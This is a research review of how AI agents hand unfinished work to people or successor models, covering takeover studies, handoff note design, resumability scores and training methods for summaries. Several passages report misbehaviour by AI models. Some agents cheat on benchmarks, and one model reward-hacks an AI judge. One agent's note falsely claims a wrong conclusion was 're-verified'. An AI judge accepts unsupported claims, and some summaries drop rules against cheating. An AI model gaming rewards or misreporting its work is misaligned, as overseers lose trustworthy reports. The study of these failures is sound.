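Researchers seem to have measured takeover by people far less than takeover by models. The main experiments with models had thousands of runs. The closest studies with people had 12 or 16 participants each, and none stopped an agent at a fixed point and timed how long a person took to finish the job.

Agents' pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) show roughly how often people add to agents' work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied 6,774 pull requests that popular open-source projects had accepted between December 2024 and July 2025. They could identify the author of each commit for four of the five agents. In 54 percent of those four agents' pull requests, every commit came from an agent. People therefore contributed commits to at most 46 percent, and probably fewer, because some of the other commits came from automated tools or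 from agents that left no identifying mark. The records don't show whether a person completed a half-finished change or only fixed a typo.

Of 263 later fixes to agents' accepted work, the same agent submitted 70 percent and people submitted 27 percent. These agents were much weaker than today's, so people may now do even less. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that in human teams, experienced members adopt abandoned code, but an agent that writes and repairs its own code leaves nobody with that experience.

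A person who takes over a pull request with many commits should check it especially carefully. Within the same project, and after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people notice an agent's mistakes when they return to its work. It reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed, but none got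 the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

In the last study, participants imagined returning to a finished task and had to judge whether the answer was right. For half the tasks, they had the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots. For the other half, they also had a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, with each item linked to the evidence.

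| | Ordinary record | With checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time taken to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance, and even the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

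People needed about four minutes to check the answer to a single question. Regaining enough understanding to continue a day's work would presumably take much longer, but the usual measures of resumption record only when a person starts to respond. An engineer could click "continue" on the migration within seconds without understanding it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of automated driving research, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. In *Souffleur* (2026), people resumed a voice conversation with an AI about three seconds after an interruption, almost always on the same topic, but they had been away for only about a minute and were returning to their own conversation.

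### What a person needs to see

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* treats "legibility of agent activity" as a critical practice. Their own studies suggest that listing and summarising an agent's steps doesn't make its activity legible, and they warn that the usual display creates "an illusion of accountability".

A report for a person should begin with the state of the work and the decision the person has to make. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list took almost nine minutes per task to review, compared with six and a half for each of the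 others. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a summary of the process makes that mistake more likely.

The steps belong in a second layer, which the person can open when something looks doubtful. Participants wanted an overview with details underneath, and several felt lost when a summary was separated from the process that produced it. The overview should make failures and gaps as easy to see as successes. In the last study, a requirement got a green tick if the agent had recorded it as met, even when it hadn't been. One participant disliked the ticks because "it just seems like it's 100% confident". Another had preferred the list of requirements in the second study because it showed what the agent couldn't find.

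The overview should also include choices the agent made without asking. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main one that points out such choices while the agent works. In a test with 16 people, it helped them notice things they had failed to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. It also increased their mental workload, particularly when its suggestions were about steps too far ahead. A handoff report should therefore list only the choices that affect what the person does next.

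A list of changes is easier to read if it describes their effects. An engineer learns more from "Customers can log in from either table" than from the name of an edited file, which can go underneath with the exact lines. The report also needs to explain how to reverse each change and what would remain afterward, such as records already copied to the new table.

Bainbridge suspected that operators would learn less about a process if a display presented it so well that they didn't have to think, and a very clear report may have the same effect. The rise in misplaced confidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. For a risky handoff, the harness could ask the person to describe the next step before showing the agent's suggestion, much as the receiving doctor restates the plan in I-PASS.

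### When to stop and ask

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, so a person or system has to stabilise it first. An agent editing files can usually stop at once, but an agent in the middle of copying a batch of customer records should normally finish the batch, record the result and check that customers can log in before it asks a question. A safe state also lets the person work without time pressure, which helps people solve problems. If the agent is unsure about its next action, it should ask before taking it. An operator who suspects that the agent is doing harm should stop it immediately, even in the middle of a batch.

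*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin's team used, including its rules for involving people. The user and the agent agree on a plan before work starts, and the user can edit any step. During the work, the user can pause the agent and take control of its browser. The agent's instructions are to do its best to complete the task before asking for help.

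Separate rules cover actions that may be impossible to undo. The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and doesn't ask before one that never is, such as scrolling. If an action is possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges each case. In the migration, the agent would count records without asking but would ask before deleting the old table. The model would have to judge copying a batch, because it is safe to repeat but hard to reverse once customers start changing the new records.

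Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a little help improves an agent's answers, using a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user had a plan, written by a person, for solving each of 162 research questions. The agent answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly alone and 51.9 percent with the simulated user, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. The comparison overstates the effect of those requests, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans in advance and supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks. It also replied immediately every time, unlike the head of data.

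Real users were less patient with some approval requests. Mozannar and colleagues report on the same sessions as Grunde-McLaughlin's first study. Half of the 12 participants thought the agent didn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to approve a new plan right after they had asked for the change. Participants did want to approve payments and emails, and several wanted the agent to ask more questions when their request was vague. Two preferred to get several questions at once. Four wanted to propose an alternative, but the agent only let them accept or reject.

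Handoffs can take up much of a person's day when they supervise several agents. If ten agents each stop five times a day and each stop takes four minutes to review, the person spends more than three hours a day on reviews. Many people would start approving requests without reading them, and the important ones would get no more attention than the rest. An agent can reduce the load by grouping its questions and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answers. For minor choices, it can state what it will do if it hears nothing by a certain time, but it must not delete customer data without explicit approval.

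### The database note for a person

Suppose the migration passes to the engineer who ordered it. The note might read:

> **Customer database migration stopped at 14:21 on 3 March, 60 percent copied**
>
> The service is online and both customer tables are in place. 600,000 of 1,000,000 records are confirmed in the new table. I sent one more batch just before stopping and don't know whether it worked.
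>
> **Decision needed**
>
> May we delete the old table when the copying is finished? Only the head of data can decide. I emailed her at 13:40 and had no reply by 14:21. The old table needs to keep its name and all its data until she agrees in writing. The copying doesn't depend on her answer.
>
> **What you should know**
> - I tried to copy everything at once, and customers couldn't log in from 10:05 until I stopped. I haven't told customer support.
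> - I switched to small batches, which are slower, but test logins have worked.
> - A customer who changes an address during a batch may lose the change. This needs a test before the copying restarts.
>
> **Going back**
>
> You can leave the copying stopped. Restoring the old code isn't safe, because it can't read the new table and would hide any changes customers have made there.
>
> **Details**
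> - Changes to the code
> - Test results
> - Current record count
> - Log of the 10:05 failure
> - Note for an agent

Each item in the last line would be a link. The note is about as long as the agent version but ordered differently. The agent version begins with files, a commit and a test command, which a model can use immediately. The engineer first needs to know whether anything is broken and what to decide, and may never open the list of files.

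The same event can also matter to different readers for different reasons. A successor model needs to know about the login failure so that it doesn't try another single large copy. The engineer also needs to know that the failure affected customers, because someone may have to explain it to them. The agent version didn't mention customer support because no model would need to contact that team.

The harness should produce both notes from the same record so that they don't contradict each other. That record should also include what the person does. If the engineer gets permission by phone or copies a few records by hand, the next agent won't find that in its predecessor's log. When users take over the browser in Magentic-UI, the interface reminds them to tell the agent what they changed. An engineer who hands the migration back should likewise use the agent's note to explain what they changed,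 when and why.

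## Scoring how resumable the work is

A team can test whether its agents' handoff notes help by interrupting an agent, giving its note to a successor and seeing whether the successor finishes the task, but the result depends heavily on who the successor is.

A strong successor can solve a task despite a useless note. Chen and colleagues stopped coding runs a quarter of the way through and, in one condition, gave Claude Opus 4.8 neither a note nor the predecessor's edits. It still solved 48.5 percent of the tasks from the original files, so a blank note would have appeared to succeed about half the time. When the runs were stopped three-quarters of the way through, it solved only 15.6 percent this way. The edited files added 56 points, compared with 14 from a summary.

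A weak successor can fail despite a good note. In the study by KC and Budathoki, Devstral completed only 27 of 110 unfinished repairs even when given its predecessor's full log.

A resumed task can also pass its final test while damage from the earlier work remains. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), agents took over just after an earlier agent had made a mistake. In one set of simulated personal apps, 84 continuations passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original mistake, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

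A score can also stay the same while the agent loses its instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether it compacted its history about twice or less per run or a low limit forced it to do so at least 15 times. But with the low limit, its summaries on one of the benchmarks dropped an average of 1.76 of the three rules against cheating. This may not have changed what the agents did, since those that cheated had begun before the first compaction.

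### Matched takeover experiments

To isolate the effect of a note, a team can use KC and Budathoki's design, in which successors start from identical copies of an interrupted run and differ only in what they receive about the earlier work. If *Y*(*B*, *s*, *h*) is the result when successor *B* continues from state *s* with handoff information *h*, the effect of the note is

*Y*(*B*, *s*, note) − *Y*(*B*, *s*, files only)

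Both runs use the same successor and start from the same state, so a clever model or an easy stopping point can't explain the difference between them. The difference could still be due to chance, so the team averages over many stopping points.

A method that takes less compute is to reuse old logs and assume that a successor would do as well after a takeover as it did in its own complete run. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption in *The Replay Gap* by switching models partway through live coding runs. After about three-quarters of the early switches, the new model's first action differed from the one in the original log. In five cases, either the log-based prediction or the live run showed a solved task, and the prediction was wrong in all five. The models were small and solved at most 3 percent of tasks alone, so this is weak evidence about success rates. But the problem is general,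 because each action changes what the agent sees next.

Gonuguntla also let each model continue its own run, to see how much results vary when nothing changes. One of the two models departed from its original run in at least 90 percent of cases, even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model give the same output every time. A team can conclude that a note had an effect only if results change by more than this ordinary variation.

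Matching the state matters even more when a team compares two predecessors. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, studied two versions of a model on simulated household chores, one trained on demonstrations and the other also trained by trial and error. They write the success rate as a product:

success = (share of runs that reach a state two actions from the goal) × (share of those that the successor finishes)

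The version trained by trial and error reached such states about six times as often, so final scores alone couldn't have shown whether it was also better at finishing from them. Liu and Qian had both versions continue from copies of the same states and found that this version was better at finishing. Similarly, any note will look good if the previous agent left the work almost done.

### Four measures

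The success rate after a takeover is hard to interpret without the success rate of uninterrupted runs on the same tasks. If an agent finishes 40 percent of tasks when uninterrupted and its successors finish 30 percent after taking over, their success rate is three-quarters of the agent's. When the successor is a different model, the team needs uninterrupted runs from both models, as in the quality recovery score of Ganz and colleagues.

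Effort shows how much rediscovery the note spares the successor:

effort saved = 1 − (effort with the note / effort with files only)

By this formula, structured notes saved Qwen 1 − 55/99 = 44 percent of its events in KC and Budathoki's study. The choice of unit can change the ranking. Compared with a free summary, the full log saved Qwen more events but fewer tokens.

The team should use the outside systems' records to count broken commitments and repeated actions, such as a second payment, an overturned choice or a table deleted without permission. These records are needed because a successor can describe the situation correctly and still act wrongly. Li and colleagues found that a structured record made successors better at reporting which operations were complete (87.3 percent, up from 77.3) but no better at keeping to a single address update (95.3 percent, compared with 95.5). In one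 task, two of six models repeated an address change that the record listed as complete. The team should count weakened restrictions separately, since Sun and colleagues found that the notes that weakened the most restrictions didn't cause the most forbidden actions.

The note is accurate if its claims are true and it includes what the successor needs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents' final reports include by counting the logged actions the reports mention. In 5,115 real coding sessions, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That low share is not necessarily a fault, because a good note leaves out most actions. The share was also about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent.

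A list of the facts needed to resume the work is a better standard. For the database migration, the list might contain the query that counts copied records, the batch with an unknown result, the login failure, the untested address problem and the ban on deleting the old table. A note that gives four of these five facts, and in which one claim in ten is false, would score 80 percent for coverage and 90 percent for truth.

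Checking notes by hand is slow, and AI judges can be too generous. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared an AI judge's verdicts on 99 claims with their own reading of the logs. They found no support for 63 of the claims, but the judge had accepted 37 of those, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. AI judges are also weak at noticing what a note leaves out, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes. A reference note written by an expert may not solve this, because all 98 that the study checked against consultation transcripts had at least one material discrepancy.

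*Slipstream* describes a check that needs no reference note. The agent keeps working with its full history while a separate process writes the summary, and a judge then compares the summary with what the agent did next. If the agent went straight back to a file that the summary doesn't mention, the summary probably left out something useful.

### A small scorecard

KC and Budathoki's published figures are enough to fill in most of a scorecard for their two kinds of note. In their tasks, the closest equivalent to a broken commitment is a repair that passed the official tests at the handoff but failed them afterwards.

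| | Qwen, free summary | Qwen, structured note | Devstral, free summary | Devstral, structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 181 | 93 | 92 | 79 | 81 |
| Events saved compared with files only | 46% | 44% | 30% | 29% |
| Unfinished repairs completed, of 110 | 31 | 29 | 18 | 23 |
| Finished repairs spoiled, of 61 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The table has no row for accuracy, which they didn't measure, and no uninterrupted runs for comparison.

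With Qwen, the free summary led to more completed repairs and the structured note to fewer spoiled ones. With Devstral, it was the other way round. Which format scores better can therefore depend on whether a team counts completed repairs or spoiled ones. The gaps are only two to five repairs, from one run each, and could easily be due to chance, so they are no basis for choosing a format.

### What interruption costs

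*ContinuityBench* (2026) adapts existing benchmarks to test how well agents resume interrupted tasks. It first runs each task without a break, then stops the agent at controlled points and resumes from the live state of the environment. The resuming agent gets either no earlier context, a structured summary, or the summary plus the full history of actions. The tests covered customer service, everyday apps and command-line work, using GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Interruption cut average success from 41.7 to 28.0 percent, about two-thirds of the original rate.

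The summary alone beat the summary with full history in 11 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence for leaving the history out, because a fair coin tossed 18 times would land heads at least 11 times about a quarter of the time. It is better evidence that more context doesn't always help. In some runs the richer context steered the agent too strongly, which resembles the anchoring that Ganz and colleagues' results suggest.

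### Finding the evidence and acting on it

Li and colleagues' Handoff State Continuity Benchmark (HSC-Bench, October 2026) tests separately whether a successor can find earlier evidence and whether it continues correctly. They ran both tests on six models, mainly comparing the most recent part of the transcript with a structured record of the same length.

The evidence test has 300 tasks based on recorded coding runs that were cut off after ten actions. The successor has to name the files and lines of code relevant to the problem. Its score, F1, combines the share of its chosen lines that are relevant with the share of all relevant lines that it chose. In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, including 41 of the 55 relevant ones, so its F1 was 2 × 41/(44 + 55) = 0.83. Average scores were much lower, at 0.03 to 0.15 with the recent transcript and 0.19 to 0.26 with the structured record. All six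 models did better with the record. The record kept 93 percent of the relevant file names that the predecessor had come across, compared with 13 percent for the recent transcript.

The other 739 tasks test continuation, and each has 8 to 17 requirements. GPT-5.4 got these results:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Requirements met in an average task | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
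| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured record | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct final state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The last row is a diagnostic in which the model received the answers. Even then, it missed something in about 15 percent of tasks, which no ordinary note could be expected to prevent. The structured record's 52.1 percent is therefore better judged against 85.3 percent than against 100. The length limit cut off 284 of the prose summaries, which put them at a disadvantage. On 429 tasks with complete summaries and equal access to information, the structured record still led by 3 points on the average score.

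With the structured record instead of the recent transcript, Kimi K2's average score fell from 82.8 to 79.5 percent, but the share of tasks in which it met every requirement rose from 27.5 to 36.5 percent. This can happen when a record helps the successor complete some tasks but lowers its score on others. Suppose two tasks have ten requirements each. A successor that meets nine in each task averages 90 percent but completes neither, while one that meets all ten in one task and six in the other averages 80 percent and completes one. Kimi K2 improved on tasks about conversations and got worse on tasks that involved tools.

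Counting only perfect tasks makes sense when a single miss can be serious, as with the ban on deleting the old table. But this score treats a wrongly filled field the same as a repeated payment, and it depends heavily on the checklist. When Li and colleagues required the order status to be correct in one more field, the structured record went from helping all six models to helping only GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 5 went from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 10. Most of the losses could be due to chance, but five of the six models no longer showed a gain. A team should therefore publish its checklist and the result for each item.

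The continuation tasks are also synthetic. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate tasks and helped screen them, which may partly explain why it scored highest. The screening removed tasks that were too easy to complete with only the recent transcript, which probably exaggerates the benefit of the structured record. In the tasks about unfinished code, the models wrote progress reports and never edited a file.

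### How a team can test its own agent

A team can run a smaller version of these experiments on its own work:

1. Choose tasks like those the agent really does, and run each one at least three times without interruption. Use a copy of the environment in which imitation payment and email services record every request. Keeping only the tasks that the agent solves every time, as Chen and colleagues did, makes later failures easier to trace to the handoff but leaves out hard tasks, so test some of those separately.
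2. Fix the interruption points before looking at the results. Include early, middle and late points, the moment after a failed check, and the moment between an outside effect and the agent's record of it. Give no warning at some of them, because a crash gives none.
3. Save the files, the log and the state of the imitation services, then check that the copies behave like the original. Gonuguntla rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands, and 99.99 percent returned the same success or error code as before. Also check that success is still possible. Of the 129 mistakes in Dokme and colleagues' collection, 15 were impossible to fix.
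4. Start successors from each saved state with only the files, with the note, and with the full log. As a control, let the original agent carry on with its own history.
5. Use the same model, the model most likely to take over in practice, and a weaker one. Ordinary rankings are a poor guide to who will do well. In *Recovery-Bench*, GPT-5 lagged on fresh tasks but did much better when it started from other agents' failed attempts. In HSC-Bench, GPT-5.4 was best at continuing and only fourth at finding evidence.
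6. Run each combination three times and compare runs that started from the same state. Report the four measures separately for each kind of interruption point.

A test with 20 tasks, three interruption points, three kinds of handoff information, three successors and three repeats requires 1,620 takeover runs. It would be reasonable to start with one successor, which requires 540.

Even that may be too few to detect a small change in success. KC and Budathoki had 181 matched pairs for Qwen with free summaries. In 16 pairs only the successor with the summary solved the task, and in 7 only the one without it did. That is a gain of 5 percentage points, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The same runs showed a clear saving in effort, so a small team will probably be able to detect a change in effort before a change in success. If the budget allows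 more runs, adding new tasks is usually more useful than repeating the old ones again.

### How a score can be gamed

The easiest way to raise a score is to interrupt the agent at points where the work is easy to resume. With structured notes, Qwen ended with a working repair in 95 percent of cases when the repair was already finished at the handoff, but in only 26 percent when it wasn't. If the repair is finished at a third of the stopping points, the combined rate is 49 percent. If it is finished at two-thirds of them, the rate is 72 percent, with no improvement in the notes. Leaving out runs that never reach the chosen stopping point can also distort the result. When Liu and Qian left out these runs, one of their main estimates changed sign, although the margin of error was wide.

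A predecessor can also write the whole answer into the note, for example the complete code of a repair it hasn't applied. The successor pastes it in and finishes in a few steps. This would be fine in real use, but the test then measures how well the predecessor solves problems rather than how well it leaves unfinished work. The harness should allow no more work on the task after the interruption and limit the length of the note. KC and Budathoki set a limit of 1,600 tokens, which is still enough for a short repair. Testers can also give the note to a successor that has the unedited files. If it succeeds almost as often as one with the edited files, the note probably contains the solution.

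The percentage of effort saved by a handoff note can be higher for an agent that leaves messier work. Suppose one agent leaves clear files, and its successors need 40 steps without a note and 30 with one. Another leaves confusing files, and its successors need 100 steps without a note and 50 with one. The second agent's note saves 50 percent of the steps and the first agent's saves only 25 percent, although the first agent's work is much easier to resume. The team should report the number of steps as well as the percentage.

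Each measure is also easy to satisfy if the others are ignored. A successor that gives up after five steps uses little effort, and one that does nothing breaks no commitments. A note with one true sentence contains no false claims. Averaging the four measures would hide these trade-offs, because a few saved steps could offset a duplicate payment.

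## Training agents to leave resumable work

Standard training gives an agent almost no practice in leaving work for others. But if an agent can raise its handoff score through a loophole, training on that score may well teach it to use the loophole.

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. Each attempt receives a reward, a number that measures how well it went, such as 1 if a repair passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the model's policy, which is how it chooses what to write next. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an attempt's thousands of choices contributed to the result.

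During training, one model usually works on the whole task in one context window and is rewarded only for finishing it. No successor reads its notes, so the model earns no more for a clear note than for a vague one, and both use tokens that could have gone to the task. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, trained a small model this way on tasks in simulated apps. They then gave it eight attempts at each task and had it update a "playbook" of tips for itself after each attempt. It solved fewer tasks than it did in eight independent attempts without a playbook.

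### How CompactionRL trains summaries

CompactionRL, a method from July 2026, has the model work from its own summaries during training. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, describe the process for coding agents with context windows of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens:

1. The agent works normally until fewer than 10,240 tokens of the window remain.
2. The harness asks the same model to summarise the earlier work, including the request, files changed, errors, decisions and pending tasks.
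3. The harness restarts the agent with the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns word for word. This can happen up to three times in a run.
4. At the end, the run earns a reward that depends only on whether the result is correct. Every part of the run receives that reward, including the summaries.

A summary that omits a crucial file path tends to cause failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. Nobody scores the summary itself, because a hand-designed score might not reflect which details the agent needs later. Step 3 carries a risk because the rebuilt context, as Li and colleagues define it, has no separate copy of the user's request, so the agent depends on the summary for that too. A harness could easily add the request in its original wording.

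The algorithm trains on each stretch of work and each summary separately. A simple version would place the final reward at the end of every one of these segments, as if the task had ended there, and so give early choices too much credit. CompactionRL therefore multiplies each segment's training signal by

(γλ)<sup>N</sup>

where *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment, and γ and λ set how quickly credit fades. Li and colleagues use γ = 1 and λ = 1 − 1/(1.5*l*), where *l* is a length in tokens. If *l* is 30,000, a summary with 24,000 tokens still to come keeps 59 percent of its signal, and one with 9,000 to come keeps 82 percent. Without this discount, one of their models solved 63.0 percent of coding tasks instead of 66.4. The drawback is that the earliest summaries, on which all later work depends, get the weakest signal.

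To test how much summaries matter, Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0 percent with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5 percent with its own, and 55.5 percent with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, a difference of 13 tasks between the lowest and highest results.

They then trained two models in several ways and tested every resulting version with compaction on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved.

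| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, but no training on the summaries' own text | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| Full CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Ordinary training raised GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score from 47.3 to 52.5 percent when it worked in a single context window, but made it slightly worse at working with compaction. GLM-4.5-Air improved in both settings.

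The agent in the third row practised working from summaries but wasn't trained to write them. That practice accounts for most of the gain on SWE-bench. Training the agent to write summaries added another 1.5 to 1.9 points, which is three or four tasks and could be chance. On Terminal-Bench, practice in working from summaries did almost nothing, and nearly all the gain came from learning to write them. An agent may therefore need to practise both.

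Training also made the summaries longer and more detailed. When Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate the summaries out of 5, they averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 after ordinary training. The largest improvement was in preserving the task's requirements (from 3.67 to 4.00). The score for recording failures rose by only 0.10, although a successor can seldom recover a failed attempt from the files.

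The trained model also performed well without the last two turns, losing only 0.4 points. Min and colleagues had found that keeping recent steps unedited alongside an ordinary summary mattered a great deal, so training may teach a model to put more of that information in the summary.

The Chinese company Z.ai used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2, a much larger open model. Li and colleagues give no figures for how much it helped there.

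*AutoCompact*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same kind of shared reward to train the summary and the work that follows, and also the decision about when to compact.

A shared reward still assigns credit crudely, because it partly penalizes an excellent summary if the agent then bungles the repair. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by having the model write several versions of a playbook after the same attempt and testing each in a fresh attempt. The algorithm compares each version only with others based on the same evidence, so a playbook written after a failed attempt can still receive a high reward. With equal computing power, this did better than ordinary training on all four benchmarks. However, the model receives no reward for leaving the playbook unchanged, which might teach it to make needless edits. Each attempt also starts the task afresh, so the method doesn't train an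 agent to leave half-finished files in good order.

### Rewarding valid notes

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to write good notes only if the model sometimes writes them already. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool for saving notes while they answered questions about whole books in a small context window. GPT-5.5 never used it, and none of GLM-5.3's 12,000 trial runs contained a valid note. When the researchers trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning alone, it almost stopped compacting its context within 20 training steps and answered from a single window.

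They therefore gave Qwen examples to imitate first. GLM-5.3 inserted notes in hindsight into about 6,000 runs, nearly all of them successful, and Qwen trained on the result. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

*R* = λ<sub>F</sub>*F* + *F*(*Y* + λ<sub>M</sub>*M* + λ<sub>C</sub>[1 − (*Y* − *p*)²])

*F* is 1 if the answer is in the right format and shows no sign of cheating, and 0 otherwise. *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct, *M* is 1 if the notes are valid, and *p* is the model's stated confidence. The λs are weights. *F* multiplies everything else, so the reward is 0 whenever *F* is 0. The last term rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly. If the model states 90 percent confidence, this term equals 0.99 of its weight when the answer is right and 0.19 when it is wrong.

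A run's notes count as valid only if the agent writes at least one in every window except the last, and fewer than five in total. No note may be the first action in a window or directly follow another note, and no two may be more than 80 percent alike. Qwen answered 66.3 percent of questions correctly after both imitation and reinforcement learning, 57.5 percent after reinforcement learning alone, and 42.4 percent after imitation alone.

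These rules teach an agent when to write a note, but they don't check whether the note is true. In a printed example, the agent has to find out where a character named Josiah travels after his health improves. In its third note, it wrote that its conclusion, New York, had been "re-verified" and was "fully supported". The note seems to satisfy every rule, but the conclusion was wrong. Because the agent had low confidence in its final answer, the harness sent it back to its first note, and this time it correctly answered Paris.

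During training, an AI judge decided whether answers were correct, and the model often learned to exploit the judge. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues responded by screening out answers that hedged, were ambiguous or ran too long, and by using a different judge for the final test. A judge that only decides whether a note looks good would probably be easier to fool than theirs, which had a correct answer to compare with.

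### Rewarding what a summary preserves

Testing how much of the original history can be rebuilt from the summary is one way to make a judge's task more concrete. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a small separate model to write summaries for other agents. The method divides a history into blocks of about 512 tokens, hides half of them, and has a frozen model (one that the training doesn't change) fill the gaps using the summary. A judge then compares each rebuilt block with the original. The summary scores higher if the frozen model recovers more of the content and invents less, and it loses a little for length.

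They also trained the same small model with a judge that simply rated each summary. An agent solved 51 percent of SWE-bench Verified using the untrained model's summaries, 54 percent using summaries from the judge-trained model, 59 percent using summaries from the reconstruction-trained model, and 63 percent using the full history. On a web research test, the agent scored 0.29, 0.41, 0.48 and 0.52, in the same order.

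Reconstruction rewards a summary for preserving information, whether or not it matters. In the customer database migration, the instruction "do not delete the old table" is perhaps 10 tokens long. In a history of 16,000 tokens, leaving it out would reduce the recovered share by about 0.1 percent, and only if it fell in a hidden block. Outdated facts also count as much as current ones. This may explain why SumOne answered only 43 percent of questions about facts that had changed, while the version trained with the simple judge answered 71 percent.

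*CoMem* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a summariser to keep the information an agent is about to use. It first records what a frozen agent does next when it has the full history. It then gives the same agent a summary and the last few turns, and rewards the summary if the agent's action is similar.

With a 32-billion-parameter agent, this training raised the share of solved coding tasks from 29.9 to 41.0 percent, about the same as with the full history. Two larger agents reached 51.0 and 62.7 percent, about six points below their results with the full history. With these two agents, summaries from the untrained model gave worse results than no summary.

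Scoring a summary only by the agent's next action misses omissions that matter later. Halfway through the migration, the next action is to copy another batch, and the agent will do that whether or not the summary mentions the ban on deleting the old table. A summary that omits the ban would get full marks until the agent reached the step where it might delete the table.

In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) compare longer stretches of text. They let a frozen model reason about a problem for 4,096 tokens, then sample eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens each. A good summary should make those continuations almost as likely as the full history did.

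At first, the best way to earn this reward was to copy the end of the history, since the next few words depend mostly on the last few. Cao and Xie therefore give weight only to words that the full history predicts better than its ending alone. Suppose the next word in the migration log is the number of the next batch. The model gives it a probability of 0.8 with the full history, 0.1 with only the ending and 0.2 with the summary. The word gets a weight of ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.1, and the summary's penalty is that weight multiplied by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4.

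In one test, the model had to solve 64 multiplication problems in a row. It got 46.9 percent right with no summaries, 72.9 percent with summaries from an untrained model and 82.2 percent with summaries from a trained model. The trained model's summaries included which problems were done 90 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the untrained model, although the reward had no explicit term for reporting progress. On competition mathematics, training the summary model raised scores by at most about two points, and with one pair of models the gain disappeared when the solver could reason for longer. None of the tests involved tools or outside effects.

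Both CoMem and Cao and Xie's method use the model with the full history as the standard to match. A summary is therefore rewarded for passing on that model's misdiagnosis of a fault, and it is not penalized for omitting a restriction the model would have ignored.

### Whether trained notes help other readers

In most of this work, the model that reads the notes during training is either the one that wrote them or a single frozen model. The writer could learn to omit whatever that reader would guess, or to use phrases that only that reader interprets correctly. Cao and Xie make their summaries sound like the solver's own thoughts, and their instructions forbid headings and any description of the reasoning from the outside. This style suits the solver, but an engineer taking over the work would find it awkward.

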